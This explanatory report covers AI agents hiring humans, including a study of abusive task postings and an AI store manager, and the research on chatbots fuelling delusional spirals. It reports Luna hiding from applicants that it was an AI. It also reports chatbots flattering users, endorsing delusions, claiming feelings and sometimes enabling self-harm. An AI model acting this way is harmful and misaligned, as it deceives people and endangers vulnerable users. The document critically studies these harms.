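RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch, 776,000 by July and 787,000 by December. About two thirds of the December total signed up in those first two weeks, and growth has almost stopped since July. These are the company's own figures, and some people join without looking for work. The lawyer who wrote JURIST's article signed up mostly out of curiosity. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, Liteplo claims the site had revenue of $20,000 a month after two weeks, or 4 cents a month for each of the 500,000 users it had then.

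In February, the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered to work for AI agents for $5 an hour, but none contacted him. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes what happened when he applied for tasks himself. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic for an AI startup, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but his contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. After two days he had earned nothing.

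Even people who finish a task may not get paid. In March a diver returned a lobster to the sea and filmed the release for a bot that had offered $270. He said he had worked two days without pay, while the bot's operators said they had sent the money, according to Futurism's *Liberation Day*.

In *Hire a human*, the El País journalist Pérez Colomé (2026) wrote that the site's success was still only "symbolic" by October. He describes an artist who paid someone $70 to stand in Budapest for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", although the artist had posted the task himself. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings. The researcher Iman YeckehZaare examined 779 listings and found that 87% were labelled "human", though nobody outside the company can check the labels.

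### A study of 303 postings

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 postings publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Software had sent 99 of them (32.7%) directly to the site.

A posting can be automated without an AI agent, because a person can write a simple program that submits tasks. The researchers found signs of software running with little supervision. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another asked for results at an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which a person would be unlikely to give a worker. But an ordinary program could do both, and an AI agent that operates a web browser would look like a human customer. The 32.7% figure is therefore a minimum for automated postings, but the figure for AI agents could be higher or lower.

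The site itself labelled 300 of the 303 postings "human", including at least 96 of the 99 automated ones. Similar mislabelling may have made the 87% in YeckehZaare's later count too high.

Two researchers independently judged which postings were a security risk, then discussed their disagreements. They found six kinds of abuse:

- creating accounts for someone else to misuse
- impersonating another person at work
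- gathering information about places or people
- inflating a social media following
- helping someone get past login checks
- exploiting the bonuses that companies pay for new customers

It is hard to say how common abuse was. The counts for the six kinds of abuse add up to 35 postings, but the total in the paper's test of screening rules is 51. Some of the cases also look harmless. Seven of the 12 information-gathering postings were requests for workers to phone a public library, and the paper's example is a request to confirm opening hours.

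The median cost was $25 per worker across all postings, though the paper's abstract gives that figure for the abuse alone. Four of the six kinds of abuse typically cost $13 or less.

The researchers wrote seven simple screening rules to catch signs such as requests to create accounts, requests to move the conversation to another app, and very low pay offered to large numbers of workers. Together the rules flagged 52 postings, only one of which the researchers considered harmless. This test favours the rules, because the researchers wrote them after classifying the same postings. The rules would probably make more mistakes on new postings, especially if posters knew about them and changed their wording. Mehta and Deshkumar also want the site to limit how fast an account can post, require a human to approve risky tasks, and tell workers whether a posting came from software.

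The study's 303 postings offered 12,049 places, since one posting can seek hundreds of workers, but workers had filled only between 0.8% and 2.4% of them, depending on which of the paper's conflicting totals is right. Of 37 postings marked as completed, 35 had no worker on record. The researchers suspect that some customers take the work and never pay. One researcher tested this by following an Instagram page as a posting requested and sending proof, but never heard back. One attempt can't show how common this is, and customers may have closed some of the 35 postings because they no longer needed the work.

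### An AI manager in a San Francisco shop

RentAHuman mostly offers single errands, but at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent managed employees for months. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the stock, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026).

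*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, TIME, August 2026) reported that Luna had dismissed an employee. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* shows that people did much of the deciding. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had given only warnings and extra training. Staff at Andon Labs then told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, which the staff reviewed and carried out.

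The shop is a useful comparison with companion chatbots because Luna could direct employees without their affection. Employees described having an AI boss as "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, but some of them worked for it anyway. Its authority came from Andon Labs, which legally employed them and guaranteed their pay. They might have been less willing to take orders from an agent with no company behind it.

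Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. When asked about this, it said that mentioning that it was an AI in a job advertisement would "confuse candidates" and put off good ones. So an employer's AI may have a reason to hide what it is even when the job is legitimate.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The company gains from the publicity, which is a reason to be cautious about its account of how independently Luna worked. But the company's account of the dismissal is unflattering, since Luna had to be reminded of its own policy.

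### Wages compared with affection

Payment can get a stranger to do a task immediately, whereas a romance scammer first has to win the target's trust. However, an AI agent has to pay for every task, while a successful romance scam brings money in. At $25 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $250,000.

Payment is also usually easier to trace. The marketplace has the written instructions and a record of the fee, and a worker who did an odd job for $10 has little reason to hide it, unlike an embarrassed victim of a romance scam. Cryptocurrency makes the payer harder to identify, but the worker can still tell the police what the task was.

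People will do fairly strange things for small sums. Pérez Colomé describes someone who accepted €9 to walk slowly in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes and film it, without being told why. Some may also accept work that should worry them. One posting for people to create accounts for somebody else drew 87 applications, though some applicants might not have gone on to do the work.

Affection can lead people to make much larger sacrifices than a $25 fee would. Some victims of romance scams hand over their savings. Affection can also keep someone helping after the money stops, when a paid worker would probably leave. Payment should be the simpler method for a single harmless errand, but affection would work better for an agent trying to get someone's savings or many months of loyalty.

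These comparisons involve different people who were asked for different things. A proper test would ask similar people for the same favour, offering some a fee and sending others a week of friendly messages first. Gressel and colleagues' app experiment had no group that was offered money.

### Where the money would come from

At present, the money AI systems use to pay people usually belongs to a person or company. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can hire people on ordinary freelance sites only if its user gives it card details or a login. The user can then see the payments and cancel the card.

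An agent could also get money from gifts. Andreessen's $50,000 gift to Truth Terminal would pay for 2,000 tasks at RentAHuman's median price. But Truth Terminal was a novelty, and later chatbots that ask for money may get less attention.

Earning money through business seems harder, at least for Luna. Ynetnews reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 over about five months, which Andon Labs blamed on lenient management and poor business sense. One shop is little evidence, and newer models may do better. An agent could also get money by fraud, including from victims who send it out of affection, and use it to pay people who know nothing about the victims.

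### Who is responsible when the worker doesn't know the purpose

An AI agent can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look innocent. English law already covers people who are unknowingly used to commit a crime. Krook describes a case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife, because she didn't know about the poison. Someone in her position is called an innocent agent, and the law treats the person who used them as the one who committed the crime.

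If a user tells an AI agent to commit a crime and the agent hires people who suspect nothing, the user is responsible and the workers are not. A worker who knows the purpose can also be guilty, and so may one who suspects it and deliberately avoids asking.

Criminal responsibility is harder to assign when nobody intended a crime. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to make a lot of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and organise meetings. The user wanted something legal, the developer did not foresee the scheme, and the workers may have thought it was an ordinary business. The agent can't be guilty, because the law does not treat it as a person.

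Krook considers whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of five such scenarios, and concludes that the party would not be liable in 9 of the 20 combinations. That count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine are the agent itself and a crime needs only one responsible person. In the pyramid scheme scenario, however, there might be no responsible person.

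Krook proposes closing the gap with strict liability (responsibility without proof of intent) for users and workers who take commonly known risks. This is easier to justify for users, who choose the agent, set its goal and provide the money. A worker who sees only one errand has little chance of recognising the risk, and workers are also the easiest people for the police to find.

According to JURIST, it is also unclear whom an unpaid worker could sue, since the contract might be with the agent's developer, the account's owner or the marketplace. JURIST also argues that the more exactly an agent specifies a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee with rights such as a minimum wage. Courts have disagreed about whether Uber drivers are employees. At Andon Market, the workers' status was clear because Andon Labs employed everyone. *From Hire to Fire* argues that US law on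 dismissals by AI should focus on the need for human involvement.

Krook discusses a proposal to tie every agent's actions to an identifiable human user. A marketplace could do this by refusing tasks from agents whose owners it had not identified. Unpaid workers would then know whom to sue, and the police would know whose instructions to examine. The proposal would not settle whether owners should be held responsible for crimes they neither wanted nor expected, but as more such crimes become known, owners will find it harder to call them unforeseeable.

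## Delusional beliefs that grow in long conversations

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot what to argue for. Other people have come to hold bizarre beliefs in conversations where the chatbot had no such instructions. Many of these people also came to see the chatbot as a friend, a lover or a conscious being.

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. Journalists often call delusions that grow in long chatbot conversations "AI psychosis", although psychosis is broader and can also include hallucinations and disorganised thought. According to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that AI has harmed them, has documented almost 300 cases.

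### A conversation that started with pi

In August 2025, the New York Times reporters Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed one case from the full transcript. That May, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, had asked ChatGPT to explain pi because his eight-year-old son had shown him a video about it. Brooks then remarked that science seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. The chatbot called this "incredibly insightful".

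Over the following days the chatbot told Brooks that he had founded a new kind of mathematics, and later that his theory could break the encryption that protects much of the internet. Brooks sent warnings to government agencies. He also had doubts, and asked the chatbot for some kind of reality check more than 50 times. It replied "Not even remotely crazy" when he asked whether he sounded crazy.

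After three weeks and about 300 hours, Brooks described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which gave it a close to zero chance of being real. He confronted ChatGPT, which then answered that the discovery was not real.

When the reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude the ChatGPT conversation to continue, both went along with the theory, so Gemini was not necessarily the more sceptical program. Brooks had probably escaped the delusion because he started a new conversation, without the earlier praise.

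### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs came from the Human Line Project, from an open survey and from journalists' referrals. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

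The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote definitions of 28 things a message might contain, such as a claim to be conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then checked every message against the definitions. The table shows some of the results, as percentages averaged across users so that the longest logs don't dominate.

| Content of message | Share of messages | Users with at least five such messages |
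|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | | |
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 19 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 19 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 19 |
| Claimed or implied feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 18 |
| Declared friendship | 10.8% | 18 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 14 |
| **User** | | |
| Declared friendship | 21.6% | 19 |
| Treated the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 19 |
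| Endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 18 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 5.8% | 15 |

Some of these percentages are probably too high. In a random check of 280 labelling decisions, Gemini marked the relevant content as present in 49, while most human raters found it in only 25. Gemini's labels were fairly reliable for consciousness (people confirmed 13 of 14 in the full check) and romance (11 of 12). People also confirmed 9 of 12 endorsements of a delusion, but only 4 of 13 claims of grand significance and 1 of 6 declarations of friendship by the chatbot.

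Emotional bonds and claims that the chatbot was conscious often appeared together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply consciousness. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message, though people who are enjoying a conversation may be more likely both to flirt and to stay. Other delusions were not romantic, and some users treated the chatbot as a research partner in inventing fantastic technologies.

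Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 10%. The 10% figure is doubtful because human raters confirmed only 3 of 10 messages that Gemini had labelled this way. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

### Training on approval and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

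The way companies train a chatbot can lead it to encourage a delusion, even if no one instructs it to. After a model has learned to continue text, people compare or rate its replies, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so this training can make a model more sycophantic.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the ratings and small-scale trials looked good.

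Brooks began his conversation after the withdrawal, so going back to the earlier version did not solve the problem.

### How earlier replies influence later ones

A language model receives the conversation so far each time it writes a reply. If the previous fifty replies called a theory a breakthrough, another reply praising it fits the text better than a sudden correction. The text includes the user's doubts, but also all the replies that dismissed them.

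In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in the logs of 19 users from the same project. They estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds that later messages would be delusional, and how quickly its influence faded. The chatbot's earlier delusional messages had the largest effect, typically about tripling the odds for its next message and multiplying the odds for the user's next message by about 1.5. A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but half of that effect was gone in less than one turn. Users therefore tended to cause sudden increases in delusional content, which the chatbot then kept going.

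Some of this apparent influence could come from the topic of the conversation or the way messages were labelled. A conversation that stays on telepathy for an hour will contain many delusional messages in a row, even if none of them leads to the next. The model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike.

Memory can carry the same material into a new conversation. ChatGPT can draw on earlier chats, and OpenAI said in 2025 that this sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase. One user in Moore and colleagues' study carried material over manually, repeatedly pasting a message that described the chatbot's personality into new conversations.

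The user's side of the loop doesn't require stupidity or illness. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a mathematical model in which sycophancy can mislead even someone who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. A simpler, invented calculation gives the idea. Suppose a woman gives her theory a 1% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. She assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to support a true theory as a false one, so each supportive reply doubles the odds. After ten such replies:

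odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3, or a probability of about 91%

Her arithmetic is correct. But if the chatbot would have supported the theory whether or not it was true, its ten replies gave her no evidence, and her confidence in the theory should still be 1%. Asking it for a reality check only adds an eleventh reply from the same source.

### Models trained to sound warmer

People may find it harder to discount praise from a chatbot they like, and training a chatbot to be warm also seems to make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warm versions of the models questions about trivia, medicine, common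 misconceptions and conspiracy theories, sometimes adding a remark that expressed the user's feelings or a false belief.

| Question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Without additions | 7.4 |
| User expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| User stated a false belief | 11.0 |
| User stated a false belief and expressed an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user wrote that they felt down about everything and thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one expressed sympathy and agreed. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. The paper's abstract reports a rise in errors of 10 to 30 points, but the averages in the table are near or below the bottom of that range.

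Retraining can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with warmth, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. All the warm models except the smallest also did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. These results are good evidence that warmth caused the errors, and they agree with Kirk and colleagues' finding that steering a model to be warmer made it more sycophantic. But the models answered single test questions and did not talk to real users, so the experiment did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

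### How newer models behave

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudoscientific ideas, and two research assistants graded every reply. Harmful behaviour included sycophancy, escalation, harmful advice and reinforcement of delusions, and GPT-4o showed about three times as much of it as GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website. GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely contradicted them.

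The results depended on how the researchers accessed the model. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API, which software developers and most automated tests use, as it did on the website. When the researchers tested one model through the API again two months later, the result reversed. A good test score may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves with users, now or after the next update.

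The comparison appeared in April 2026 but included no model released that year, so it can't show how current chatbots would have done. Its twenty-turn conversations were also short compared with Brooks's, which lasted three weeks. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that safety tests should follow the whole course of a conversation because users drift into delusion over days or weeks. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI listed safeguards in long conversations among the things it had to improve.

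### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people may be in both groups. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, a figure that Kirgis and colleagues take from the company's chief executive, so the percentages would represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

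Both estimates are rough. The signs are so rare that a small change in the detection method can change the numbers a lot, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Software that looks for signs in messages also can't diagnose anyone.

The figures also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about 1 person in 300, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are psychotic for other reasons. How the chatbot replies still matters for those people. On OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations about mental health, an updated GPT-5 gave replies that met the company's definition of acceptable 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version from two months earlier.

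### Whether chatbots cause delusions

*Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) was covered by Futurism in October 2026, under a headline saying that the AI chatbots tech companies are "aggressively pushing" appeared to be causing serious psychological harms. The paper reviews earlier research, including Mehta and colleagues' analysis, and has no new data from users or chat logs, so it does not independently confirm what the logs show. Its claim is also more cautious than the headline: AI probably amplifies existing vulnerabilities rather than causing mental illness directly. Moore was similarly cautious about his own study, saying in Harrison Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (2026) that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

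This caution is warranted because everyone in the chat-log studies had already come to harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion. The studies had no comparison group of people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well, and those people may have received just as much flattery. News coverage is selective too. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed media reports of psychiatric harm and found that the reports concentrated on the most severe outcomes, especially suicides among young people.

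The content of delusions also reflects the technology of the time. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, and later patients had delusions about radio and television. Someone becoming manic may sleep little and write to a chatbot all night, in which case the long conversation is a symptom of the illness. *Technological folie à deux*, named after a psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people, suggests that people with existing mental illness may be at greater risk, particularly if they are isolated or have trouble testing their beliefs against reality.

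A case that Joseph Pierre and colleagues published in 2025 shows how hard it is to separate the causes of these delusions. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping too little and taking prescription stimulants. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic drugs. The psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped those drugs, restarted the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily.

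The chatbot's replies may still do harm. Brooks had no history of mental illness, and the experiments on conspiracy theories showed that a chatbot can strengthen an ordinary person's false belief within minutes. An illness can also have several causes, and a person who was already vulnerable might have stayed well, or recovered sooner, if the chatbot had disagreed. No one yet knows how often that is the case.

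### A study that could establish cause

Researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot that feeds delusions. But a company with a less sycophantic model ready could give it to a random half of its users first and to the rest a few months later. If fewer people in the first group developed delusions during those months, the difference in models would be the likely cause.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania with the old model, and that the new one would cut this by a fifth, to 0.056%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number of people in each group would have to be about:

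7.84 × (0.0007 + 0.00056) ÷ (0.0007 − 0.00056)² ≈ 504,000

A university could hardly recruit a million people, but a company with 800 million weekly users could run the trial on a small fraction of them. Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment on warmth had 2,028 participants, and only one or two of them would be expected to show such signs.

The company should not rely on the messages alone to measure the outcome. Someone whose chatbot starts to disagree may stop telling it about their beliefs, so the signs would disappear from the logs even if the person was no better. Clinical interviews or, with consent, medical records would avoid this. A questionnaire about how strongly people hold unusual beliefs, and how much those beliefs preoccupy and distress them, could also detect milder changes and would need far fewer participants than a count of rare illnesses.

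Maurich Novelli and colleagues also call for studies that follow people over time and track how their confidence in their beliefs changes. If these studies began before people used chatbots heavily, they could show whether the symptoms or the long conversations came first. They would not rule out a third cause, such as a bereavement that led to both, so the randomised trial would be stronger evidence.
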